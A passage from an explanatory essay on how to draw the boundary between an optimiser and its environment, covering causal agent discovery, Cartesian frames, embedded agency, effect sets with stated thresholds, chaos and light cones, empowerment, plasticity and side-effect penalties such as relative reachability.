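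The labels are also "only meaningful relative to the choice of which variables are included", as Kenton and colleagues write. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If a modeller includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. All three descriptions are reasonable, because somebody did choose a blueprint to make a thermometer that gives correct readings.

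Leaving detail out of a model can also change the number of agents the procedure finds. In some learning programs, a "critic" tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" tries to choose the actions the critic rates highest. The procedure finds two agents when the model has variables for both parts, but only one when the model is coarser. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

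The procedure provably identifies all agents correctly under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally in every situation and that the experimenter can make a variable depend on its causes in any way. These assumptions are demanding for a real program. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may label other things as decisions too. It also fails when a human and a robot assistant share a utility, because it then attributes all their decisions to one agent.

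Even so, the test depends less on the observer's choices than the search for blankets does. Two experimenters who agree on the variables, and on how to measure and set them, should get the same result if their experiments work. They don't have to agree beforehand on which things are agents or what their goals are. Kenton and colleagues also narrow the choice of variables by advising experimenters to use ones that somebody cares about and that can be clearly measured and changed. But experimenters can still choose different levels of detail, and different reference frames in Abel and colleagues' sense.

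### Cartesian frames

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) offer a way to describe many possible lines and the relations between them, rather than trying to find the right one. Given a set W of possible worlds, a Cartesian frame is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of possible states of the environment, and · combines a member of each into a world in W. We can write a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

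Garrabrant's earlier post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses the example of somebody who may or may not carry an umbrella, in rain or in sun. There are four possible worlds, and the obvious frame is:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The same four worlds also fit into a different frame. We can keep the agent's options and let the environment settle whether the weather suits them:

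| | Weather suits the choice | Weather doesn't suit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in sun | no umbrella in rain |

Both tables satisfy the definition, but they differ in what the agent affects. To find the effect of leaving the umbrella at home, we hold the column fixed and change the row. In the first table the rain continues, while in the second, under "weather suits the choice", it turns into sunshine. We know the second frame is absurd as a description of the weather because people have left umbrellas at home and the rain hasn't stopped. The definition of a frame contains no such evidence, so the modeller has to supply it.

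The framework has its own, stricter notion of influence. An agent controls a property of the world if it has one option that guarantees the property and another that prevents it, whatever the environment does. In both tables, the agent controls the umbrella but not the weather. But this notion is too strict to define effects. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor might strike before the agent is born. The agent can still guarantee that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor, but there is no property that it can both guarantee and prevent, so it controls nothing. Yet whenever there is no meteor, its choice affects whether it has an umbrella.

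Frames are more useful for tracking what happens when the line moves. Suppose f(x, y, z) is the world that results when a SAT solver gives answer x, the operating system allocates memory in way y, and the user responds in way z. If we count the solver and the operating system as one agent, the agent chooses the pair (x, y) and the environment supplies z. If we count only the solver as the agent, it chooses x and the environment supplies (y, z). Either way, f(x, y, z) is the same. Garrabrant and colleagues call the change from the first frame to the second "externalising", because it moves some of the agent's choices into the environment, and they call the reverse "internalising".

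Moving the line this way also changes what the agent can observe. Here, an agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact in any way it likes. Somebody who sees the weather before leaving has two further options, to carry the umbrella only in rain or only in sun. If we internalise the weather, so that the agent chooses both umbrella and weather, it controls everything and observes nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that, if there is at least one possible environment, an agent can never both control and observe the same property. If it could both control and observe whether it carries an umbrella, it could carry one exactly when it isn't carrying one. What the agent can observe and control follows from how the modeller has divided the world, whereas the standard definition of an environment requires the modeller to fix the interface first.

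The drawback is that the framework takes free choice for granted. A program that follows fixed instructions produces one output for a given input, so the modeller has to decide which other outputs to list as its options. The modeller also has to choose the set of worlds and how finely to distinguish them. The forum post *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports a conversation in which Demski did not think that any existing framework, including Cartesian frames, captured the boundaries of agents, but saw no fundamental reason why a suitable mathematical structure couldn't exist. The exchange was later removed from a longer article because Demski had changed his mind, at least about Markov blankets.

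### Letting the environment run the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, start from the fact that a real computer is part of the world. The usual model of reinforcement learning treats the agent's computation as separate from the environment, so the environment can't alter the agent's memory or code.

They remove this separation in two stages. In the first, the agent proposes the program that it will run at the next step, and the environment returns the program that it will actually run, which may be different. The environment can therefore alter or destroy the agent, but an imaginary computer of unlimited power still runs the agent's code from outside. In the second stage, the environment does this computing as well. Actions and observations disappear from the mathematics, and the value of a history is

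V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π₁ is the program that the designers install, and πₜ is what the environment has made of it by step t;
- ρ gives the probability of each possible πₜ after a given history;
- u scores the history so far, from 0 to 1;
- γₜ is the weight of step t, and all the weights add up to 1.

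The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value, among those no longer than a set limit.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, which moving patterns from outside the square can destroy. The score is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Suppose that only the next two steps count, each with a weight of ½. If one initial program keeps the heart alive with probability 0.9 at each step, its value is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.855. A program with a probability of 0.5 at each step has a value of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375, so the first is better.

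After the first step, the agent may drift from its original cells, and Orseau and Ring write that the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear". From then on, πₜ is just the part of the environment that the score depends on, which could be the whole grid. Orseau and Ring list the boundary's location among the questions their framework allows people to discuss, and don't claim to answer it.

Of the proposals, this one comes closest to doing without a line, but it still has one at the start, around the initial program. The designers also have to choose the limit on that program's length, the score, the weights and the model ρ. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about ρ for our own universe. They accept that, for narrow AI, their framework could be seen as a step backward, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

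To list the agent's effects, though, we may only need to draw the line at the start. We could run the automaton twice from the same surroundings, with two different initial programs, and compare the grids. We would have to know which cells we replaced at the beginning to do this, but not which cells belong to the agent at step 1,000.

### Choosing from the inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent has to reason about a world that contains it. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to improve. Alexei is outside the game, which he sees only on a screen and influences only with a controller. He can hold a complete model of the game in his head and doesn't have to think about himself. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about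 and change herself, and is made of the same kind of material as everything else.

Alexei can compare actions by predicting how the game would respond to each. Emmy's own action is one more fact about the world, and if she can predict it, the alternatives become hard to evaluate. Suppose she can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. If she is certain that she will take the five, the probability that she takes the ten is zero. To calculate what she should expect given that she takes the ten, she would have to divide by zero, so the answer is undefined.

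A program that relies on logical proof may do even worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", and takes the five if it finds one. Taking the five makes the first half of the statement true. It also makes the second half true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

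Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. A robot that nearly always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, but only because it associates turning right with damage.

In each case the agent is wrong about the effects of an action it doesn't take. An outside observer can find those effects more easily, by setting the program's output to "ten" and seeing that it receives ten dollars. This is an intervention, written do(output = ten). But the observer has to identify the output as something that can be set separately from the reasoning that would normally produce it. Listing effects therefore still requires a place to intervene, though not a lasting boundary.

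*Embedded Agency* describes a case in which where to draw the line is disputed. If two robots have had the same experiences and run the same code, each might think that it controls both robots or only itself, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself". The same choice arises if two computers run identical SAT solvers on the same formula. Changing the optimiser's answer changes one printout if the optimiser is the process on one machine, but both printouts if it is the algorithm that both machines run.

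## How would one list everything an optimiser affects, and where does the list end?

Suppose two observers agree on the inner boundary. The optimiser is one process on one machine, and they know where its output appears. If the 2019 commenter was right, they could, in theory, list everything it affects, but they would still need a rule for what goes on the list. The rule below is a reconstruction from standard causal modelling.

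### A definition with four parameters

The observers first make four choices:

- a list of variables outside the optimiser, for example whether a fuse has blown;
- a horizon T, after which they stop looking;
- a baseline, for example leaving the program off;
- a threshold θ, which a difference has to exceed before it counts.

A variable X from the list is in the effect set if, at some time t no later than T,

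d(P(Xₜ | do(run)), P(Xₜ | do(baseline))) > θ.

P(Xₜ | do(run)) is the probability distribution of X at time t when somebody starts the program, and P(Xₜ | do(baseline)) is its distribution under the baseline. The function d measures how far apart two distributions are. A common choice is total variation. To calculate it, we take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible value of X, ignoring the sign, then add up these differences and halve the sum. For a variable with only two values, such as "blown" and "intact", total variation is the size of the difference between the two probabilities of "blown".

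In the commenter's rig, starting the program causes a power surge. Suppose the fuse blows with probability 0.9 if somebody starts the program and 0.01 if nobody does. The difference is 0.89, so the fuse is in the effect set unless the threshold is very high. A neighbour on the same circuit complains with probability 0.03 if the program runs and 0.01 if it doesn't. The difference is only 0.02, so the complaint is in the effect set at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.05.

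The other parameters matter as much as the threshold. If the observers forgot to list the neighbour as a variable, the complaint is left out at any threshold. It is also left out if the horizon is one minute and the neighbour waits until morning to complain. If the baseline is a different program in the same rig, the fuse is left out, as before, and so is the complaint.

The complaint has a smaller difference than the fuse because it is further along a chain of causes. If the program influences the neighbour only through the fuse, the complaint's difference of 0.02 is the fuse's 0.89 multiplied by about 0.022, which is how much a blown fuse raises the probability of a complaint. Suppose a complaint raises the probability of a letter from the landlord by 0.5. The letter's difference is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which doesn't exceed even the lower threshold. Total variation cannot increase along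 a chain like this, where each link depends on the program only through the link before it. A threshold therefore ends most such chains after a few uncertain links.

A low threshold also takes more data to apply. If the observers run the program on 100 evenings and leave it off on another 100, they should expect about three complaints with it on and one with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 evenings of each kind, they should expect about 30 and 10, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

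Total variation measures how much the probabilities differ, but not how large the change is. Suppose the room is at exactly 20 degrees with the program off and 20.001 degrees with it on, because the processor gives off heat. The two distributions have no value in common, so the distance between them is 1, which is the maximum and larger than the distance for the fuse. If the variable is instead whether the room is above 21 degrees, the distance is 0. Observers who care about the size of a change must therefore choose variables that reflect it or use a different distance. Designers of penalties for side effects face the same choice.

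### Running and choosing

So far we have compared running the program with not running it, which gives the effects of running it. We can also find the effects of its choice of answer by letting it run in both cases and changing only the answer, comparing P(Xₜ | do(output = y)) with P(Xₜ | do(output = y′)).

Suppose the program is a SAT solver, and its output is the value it assigns to the first variable in the formula, "true" or "false". The computer has a battery, so the solver finishes even if the fuse blows. A lamp, also with a battery, comes on if the output is "true" and otherwise stays off. The probabilities are then as follows:

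| | Program off | Output "true" | Output "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuse blows** | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Neighbour complains** | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Lamp comes on** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fuse is an effect of running but not of choosing, because it blows with the same probability whatever the solver prints. The lamp is an effect of choosing, because the choice of output changes its probability of coming on by 1. It is also an effect of running if, say, half the formulas lead to the output "true", since it then comes on with probability 0.5 when the solver runs and never otherwise.

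Something can be an effect of choosing without being an effect of running. If every formula happened to lead to the output "false", the lamp would stay off whether or not the solver ran, so it would no longer be an effect of running. It would still be an effect of choosing, because setting the output to "true" would turn it on.

The commenter's rig works on every program because it produces only effects of running, whereas *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, the 2026 preprint on agenthood, is concerned with effects of choosing. The preprint defines agency as making a difference, which requires at least two feasible policies that lead to measurably different futures outside the agent. It measures this by empowerment, the most information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action sequence can convey to a later outcome. One of its test systems changes from step to step but has only one available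 action, so its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two or three steps. Running such a system could still blow fuses, but that would not be an effect of choosing.

Another test in the preprint shows how an observer can attribute to an agent an effect it doesn't have. In this test, an external schedule determines what happens next, whatever the agent does. The agent's empowerment is therefore 0 bits, but a modeller who treats the schedule as the agent's action gets 1 bit. The observers of the SAT solver could make the same mistake if a timer controlled a second lamp. If they set the timer by hand, thinking it was the solver's output, they would wrongly conclude that the solver's answer controls that lamp.

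### A coin that still looks fair

Comparing distributions can also miss an effect. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and covers it with a cup before the solver finishes. A mechanical arm then turns the coin over if the output is "true" and leaves it alone if the output is "false". When somebody lifts the cup, the chance of heads is 50% for either output, so comparing the distributions doesn't reveal that the output affected the coin.

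The coin shows heads with probability 0.5 after either output, so the total variation is 0 and the coin is not in the effect set. But each time, a different output would have made the coin show the other side, so it seems wrong to say that the output had no effect on it.

One solution is to add a variable for whether the coin still shows the side it landed on. The probability that it does is 0 after "true" and 1 after "false", so the difference is 1. But the observers have to think of the variable, and they need a record of the toss to measure it.

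We could instead compare individual cases: hold the toss fixed, change the output and check whether the coin ends up different. This comparison finds the effect without any extra variable. It is easy in a computer simulation, which we can run twice with the same random numbers and a different output. Outside a simulation, nobody can run the same case twice. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, quotes the physicist John Bell, who found it a great inconvenience that "the real world is given to us once only". Bell observed that when we repeat an experiment, the hands of the clock and the moons of Jupiter have moved. In a theory, however, we can change one element and calculate what follows.

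The commenter was therefore right to say "in theory". With a complete model of the room, we could list everything that would have been different in a particular case. With experiments alone, we can only compare groups of cases, and we have to assume that Jupiter's moons don't matter.

### How small causes spread

If we compare individual cases, the list becomes enormous. Palmer repeats a calculation, first reported by the physicist Michael Berry, of how quickly a tiny disturbance spreads through a gas. It treats air molecules as hard balls of radius R, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, that travel a distance l of about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions.

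If something slightly changes a molecule's direction, the molecule hits the next one in a slightly different place. Because the molecules are round, it then bounces off at a noticeably different angle. Each collision multiplies the change in angle by about l/R, which is 1,000, so after M collisions

Δθ_M ≈ (l/R)^M Δθ₁,

where Δθ₁ is the change in angle at the first collision.

Palmer applies this to a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy, about 10²² metres away. Its wing has a mass m of 10⁻⁵ kilograms and moves by Δr, one centimetre. This changes the wing's gravitational pull on a molecule on Earth, and so changes the molecule's acceleration by

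Δa = 2GmΔr/r³,

where G is the gravitational constant and r is the distance. The result is about 10⁻⁸³ metres per second squared. The molecule has about τ = 10⁻⁹ seconds until its next collision, so Δθ₁ ≈ τ²Δa/R. Palmer gives this as 10⁻⁹⁰, although his inputs lead to a value nearer 10⁻⁹¹. The discrepancy hardly matters when each collision multiplies the angle by 1,000. After about 30 collisions, or 30 billionths of a second, the molecule is moving in a completely different direction.

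Palmer's figure for the uncertain position of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe is about 50 collisions. Hammett's teaching note on chaos gives about 60, as does Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, a popular account of Berry's work. Palmer doesn't list his inputs for the electron, but his formula gives about 45 if the electron is 10²⁶ metres away and moves by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom. These differences are small given how sensitive the result is to the multiplier. If each collision multiplied the angle by about 300 instead of 1,000, a figure of 50 collisions would become 60.

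The formula also needs correcting, because it uses the whole change in the pull on one molecule, and neighbouring molecules feel almost the same change. If they all felt exactly the same change, the gas would move as a whole and every collision would still happen. The formula should use the difference in pull between molecules about 10⁻⁷ metres apart, which is smaller by a factor of about 10²⁹. This adds about ten collisions to the butterfly's 30, so the conclusion still holds.

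An optimiser is usually much closer than Andromeda. Suppose a SAT solver's answer determines whether a one-gram part of a printer moves by a centimetre. For a molecule ten metres away, the formula gives about 9 collisions, or 12 with the correction, so the paths of the air molecules in the room depend on the solver's answer well within a microsecond.

Palmer writes that once something has disturbed the molecules of the atmosphere in this way, the uncertainty takes only a couple of weeks to reach large-scale weather, such as a tornado in Texas. If we compare individual cases, the tornado belongs on the solver's list.

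### Would the same molecules have moved differently?

The calculation assumes that molecules have exact positions and obey classical mechanics. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) uses a similar formula to argue that quantum uncertainty also grows with each collision. It finds that in air and water this uncertainty is so large that it is unclear which molecules will collide next. It also traces the randomness of a coin toss to the random motion of molecules in the human nervous system.

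Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, calls it misleading to claim that chaos amplifies quantum indeterminacy. Chaos magnifies any uncertainty, but quantum mechanics eventually suppresses chaos in an isolated system. Berry estimates that Saturn's moon Hyperion would begin to lose its chaotic tumbling after about 37 years if nothing disturbed it. Sunlight prevents this, because the impact of even a single photon can destroy the quantum effect that suppresses chaos. Berry therefore disputes how the randomness arises, but agrees that chaos occurs in real systems, because they are not isolated.

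Quantum randomness complicates comparisons of individual cases. The coin under the cup had already landed when the solver printed its answer, so we could hold the toss fixed. If a chance event happens after the answer, there may be no fact about how it would have turned out had the answer been different, and so no fact about whether the same tornado would have formed. Comparing distributions avoids this problem because it requires only the probability of a tornado after each answer.

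Palmer has a more radical doubt, based on superdeterminism, an approach to quantum mechanics that several specialists have dismissed with derision. In his model, changing one detail of the universe while keeping everything else fixed can contradict the laws of physics, so some comparisons of individual cases are impossible even in theory. However, he requires ordinary "what if" reasoning to remain valid for variables measured with limited precision, so it would still work for fuses and lamps even if he is right.

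### Where the list ends

The speed of light sets a firm limit on the list, because nothing the program causes, including changes in gravity, can travel faster. All its effects must therefore be inside its future light cone, the places and times that light leaving the program could reach. One second after the program starts, that light has travelled about 300,000 kilometres, not quite as far as the Moon. After a year, it has still not reached the nearest star beyond the Sun. For the same reason, the Andromedan butterfly must have flapped its wing more than two million years ago to disturb the air on Earth today.

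The light cone is a boundary that no observer has to choose, but it is too wide to be useful. It is the same for a SAT solver as for a program that prints the date, if both start at the same place and time. It also contains many things that the solver doesn't change. For example, a sealed box of gas holds the same number of atoms whatever the solver prints, even if each atom ends up somewhere else.

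Other variables are harder to classify as affected or unaffected. A forum discussion, *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds*, is about one mole of argon at room temperature in a box one metre on each side. A forecaster knows the position and velocity of every atom, except that one atom is out of place by 10⁻¹⁰ metres in an unknown direction. The forecaster must predict which half of the box will contain more atoms after 20 seconds. The person who posed the problem thought the forecaster would be right no more than 51% of the time, while another participant, habryka, expected more than 99.999%.

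One participant estimated that such an error grows by a factor of roughly three to seven in the time an atom takes to cross the box, about 1/400 of a second, and so reaches its maximum within about a tenth of a second. Others pointed out that the gas also contains faint sound waves, which a single misplaced atom would hardly alter. If these waves lasted long enough, it might be possible to use them to predict which half would be fuller. The answer seemed to depend on how fast the waves fade, and participants had guesses but no calculation that settled it. If a solver's answer moved that one atom, the solver's list would therefore include the atoms' paths but not their total number, and participants would still disagree about whether it should include which half is fuller.

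Comparing distributions gives a much shorter list. As Hammett notes, butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July. Chaos can make it rain six times in the month instead of seven, or on 28 July instead of 30 July, but the statistics of the weather remain predictable. The solver's answer may therefore change whether it rains on a particular day three months ahead, but not the probability of rain, as with the coin under the cup.

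This follows because total variation can't grow along a chain of causes. We are already so uncertain about where each molecule is that a shift as small as the butterfly's makes practically no difference to the distribution. Later collisions magnify the shift, but they also magnify our uncertainty, so the difference between the two distributions stays negligible.

Neither comparison gives quite the list we might have expected, because comparing distributions leaves out the coin and comparing individual cases includes almost all the weather. We can get closer by comparing distributions given what somebody could have recorded beforehand. If we know that the coin landed heads, the probability that it shows heads afterwards is 0 if the output is "true" and 1 if it is "false", so the coin is in the effect set. No such record exists for the weather, because nobody can measure the atmosphere's molecules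 precisely enough. But this means that what observers can record also helps determine what counts as an effect.

### Stated choices instead of a line

Under this proposal, the environment extends as far as the optimiser's effects. The light cone limits those effects, but how far they extend within it depends on the variables, horizon, baseline and threshold. Somebody has to choose these four parameters, so the proposal still requires a choice about the outer boundary, although it seemed to avoid one.

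A defender of the proposal can reply that a boundary set by stated parameters is better than one whose basis is unstated. Two observers who disagree over whether the solver's environment is the room or the building have no obvious way to settle the matter. But if one uses a threshold of 0.05 and the other 0.01, they can see why only the second has listed the neighbour's complaint, and can agree that both lists are correct. They can also test how much an entry depends on their choices. With the program off as the baseline, the fuse is listed at every threshold below 0.89, but the complaint only below 0.02.

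*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* explicitly states what counts as outside the agent, how far to look ahead, how coarsely to describe the system, and which policy keeps the system going. In its main example, an agent moves left or right around a ring. In one version, the distance of a move depends on the stage of a repeating cycle, so the order of moves matters more than in the other version. At a horizon of one step, median empowerment is about 1.05 bits in both versions. At two steps, it is 1.66 bits with the cycle and 1.12 without, so the difference appears only at the longer horizon.

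The preprint also shows why one needs to state a threshold. It compares moving right then left with moving left then right, from the same starting state. The total variation between the resulting positions is 0.672 with the cycle and 0.096 without it. According to the accompanying text, the results without the cycle coincide up to numerical tolerance, but 0.096 is a difference of almost ten percentage points. It would count as an effect with a threshold of 0.05 but not 0.1. Readers can notice this only because the preprint gives the figure, which supports the defender's reply.

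The example doesn't show that these are the right choices. The preprint has a single author, uses a tiny artificial world, and explicitly draws no conclusions about goals, consciousness or real organisms.

Stating a parameter also doesn't justify it. The owner of the rig could choose a horizon of one minute, state it, and truthfully report that the program has no effect on the neighbours within that time. The list of variables is a more serious weakness, because even honest observers can't include an effect that nobody has thought of, and that may be the effect they most need to know about.

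The defender is therefore right that stating the parameters makes disagreements easier to resolve, but it doesn't remove the arbitrariness that the commenter hoped to avoid. It does let people choose parameters that suit their purpose. An electrician checking the wiring has good reason to list the fuses, compare against the rig with the program off, and stop after a minute. A landlord who has to deal with complaints should list the neighbours and wait at least until the next morning.

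## How can the size of an optimiser's effects be measured?

A list of effects doesn't show whether one optimiser affects the world more than another, because a program that dims ten lamps and one that ruins ten machines could have equally long lists. Researchers have quantified influence by measuring how much an agent's choices could change what happens later. They have also measured how far an agent's actions move the world from a baseline, usually to penalise unwanted side effects.

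### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information that an agent could send from its actuators, the parts it acts with, to its own sensors by way of the environment. They suggest that organisms with no more specific goal may do well to seek states where it is high, because it reflects how many options they have. For an agent that picks a sequence of n actions in advance, empowerment is

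E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

A is the sequence of actions and S is what the sensors register afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S once we know A. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its sequences. If each sequence fully determines the sensor reading, H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013).

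Suppose an agent on a grid can sense its own position and has four possible moves: north, south, east and west. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Its empowerment over one step depends on where it stands:

- in the open, it can reach four squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits;
- in a corridor, it can go either way along it or stay put by moving into a wall, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits;
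- in a dead end, it can leave or stay put, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The agent has the same four actions in all three places, and only the walls differ. This supports the 2019 commenter's claim that a list of actions does not determine their effects.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon. An agent in the open can make more than a million different sequences of ten moves, but they end on only 121 different squares, so its ten-step empowerment is about 6.9 bits. Klyubin and colleagues note that in a uniform grid, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. It jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something the agent can manipulate, such as a pushable box.

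Unreliable actions convey less information. Suppose a program tries to switch a lamp on or off, but one time in ten the lamp does the opposite. Knowing the program's choice leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the program's empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Empowerment describes what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, not a score for a particular controller. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the best distribution of actions only to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do.

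Empowerment measures the effects that an optimiser's choices could have, including effects that never happen. A SAT solver whose output controls a lamp that it can sense has an empowerment of 1 bit, even if the lamp never comes on. A program that printed random answers on the same machine would also have an empowerment of 1 bit.

An agent's empowerment can also depend on what it knows. In the earlier example of a coin under a cup, the solver's output determines whether a mechanical arm turns the coin over. The solver's empowerment over the coin is 0 bits if it sees only the final side, but 1 bit if it also knows how the coin landed. Salge and colleagues report that knowing more about the state of the world beforehand can raise an agent's average empowerment but never lower it.

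### Effects the agent cannot observe

Effects that never reach the agent's sensors add nothing to its empowerment. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is. If the robot blocked a fire exit with the box, its empowerment would be the same as if the box had never moved.

Klyubin and colleagues chose this restriction because they wanted a quantity that an organism could use to guide its own behaviour. They distinguish what the agent can perceive from what an all-knowing observer would detect, and conclude that "the environment" becomes a by-product of the agent's sensors, actuators and body. Their definition is narrower than the commenter's proposal because it includes only effects the agent can notice. Both it and the standard definition of an environment in reinforcement learning leave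 out the neighbour's flat that a heating controller warms through the wall.

An outside observer can avoid this restriction by measuring how much information reaches some other variable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines a "sensor" as a choice of which parts of the future state to count. If we choose the temperature of the neighbour's flat, the controller has some empowerment over it. But we then have to choose the variables ourselves, as we do for an effect set.

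### Plasticity

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues measure influence in the other direction, from what an agent observes to what it does. They call this plasticity. It builds on directed information, a quantity that Massey introduced in 1990. If an agent acts first at each of n steps and then observes the result, the directed information from its observations to its actions is

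I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. Each term measures how much the observations so far reduce our uncertainty about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already tell us. Plasticity is the largest value of this sum over whatever set of environments we are considering. With only one environment in the set, it is just the sum for that environment. The full definition also allows any two periods, so we could measure how much Monday's observations influence Friday's actions.

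An agent has positive plasticity in an environment exactly when its observations help predict at least one of its actions in this way. A heating controller that switches on and off on a fixed schedule has none, because the temperature doesn't affect when it switches.

The definitions of an agent and an environment have the same form, so an environment can also have empowerment over an agent. The paper's first main result is that, if we measure empowerment as directed information from actions to observations, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the environment's plasticity equals the agent's empowerment. For example, the information that passes from a building to its heating controller is both the controller's plasticity and the building's empowerment.

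The other main result is that an agent can't have maximum empowerment and maximum plasticity over the same period. The two add up to the total information that its actions and observations share, which is limited by how many different actions and observations there are. Over n steps, the sum is at most n log₂ k, where k is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. For a controller with two actions and three temperature readings, this limit is one bit per step. The paper's formula, as written, uses one step fewer, which appears to be a mistake because an agent with two actions can convey a bit in a single step.

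Abel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The mouse learns something new at every step but has no control. In the room at the other end, the lever determines the light, so the mouse has full control and learns nothing about the coin. The rooms in between change gradually from one extreme to the other. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity.

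### What a definition by effects leaves out

Plasticity also reveals a gap in the proposal to define an optimiser's environment as everything it affects. Suppose each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, and a forecaster predicts rain if her instruments indicate a wet day. If the instruments are perfect, the weather conveys one bit of information to each forecast. The forecast conveys nothing back, because it doesn't change the probability of rain. A definition based only on effects therefore leaves the weather out of the forecaster's environment, even though the weather shapes her behaviour.

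If we compared individual cases, the weather would again count as part of the forecaster's environment, since even their breath eventually changes which days are wet. But that effect has nothing to do with forecasting, and comparing individual cases would not help with every example. An astronomer observing a star that exploded thousands of years ago cannot affect the explosion, however we make the comparison.

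Defining an optimiser's environment by what it affects also leaves out some programs' inputs. For example, the formula given to a SAT solver determines its answer, but the solver doesn't change the formula, so the formula isn't in its environment. A printout of the answer is in its environment, even if nobody reads it.

We could close the gap by including everything that affects the optimiser as well as everything it affects. This would fit Agre and Horswill's remark that distant events belong to a person's environment if they affect that person's life. But we would then have to choose variables, a horizon, a baseline and a threshold for influence in both directions. We also don't need the wider definition to decide whether a system is an optimizer_2, because a system can't push something in any direction without affecting it. The effects proposal therefore works better for identifying what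 an optimiser acts on than for describing its surroundings.

Plasticity does not measure everything that shapes an optimiser. Abel and colleagues point out that it is always zero in a deterministic environment, where the agent's past actions fully determine what it observes. They explain that this is because the environment could not have been otherwise. If a trainee forecaster practises on a recording of last year's weather that is the same every time, her plasticity is zero, even if every forecast follows the recording. To detect the recording's influence, we would have to swap it for another and see whether her forecasts changed.

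### Measuring side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to prevent damage that a designer had not thought to forbid. A robot with the task of crossing a room quickly might walk into a vase because nobody mentioned vases. But a blanket ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

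r − β d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking into the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But if the agent can't get back at all, the penalty is at its maximum whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline:

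d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) describes how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it also gets smaller the more steps the agent needs.

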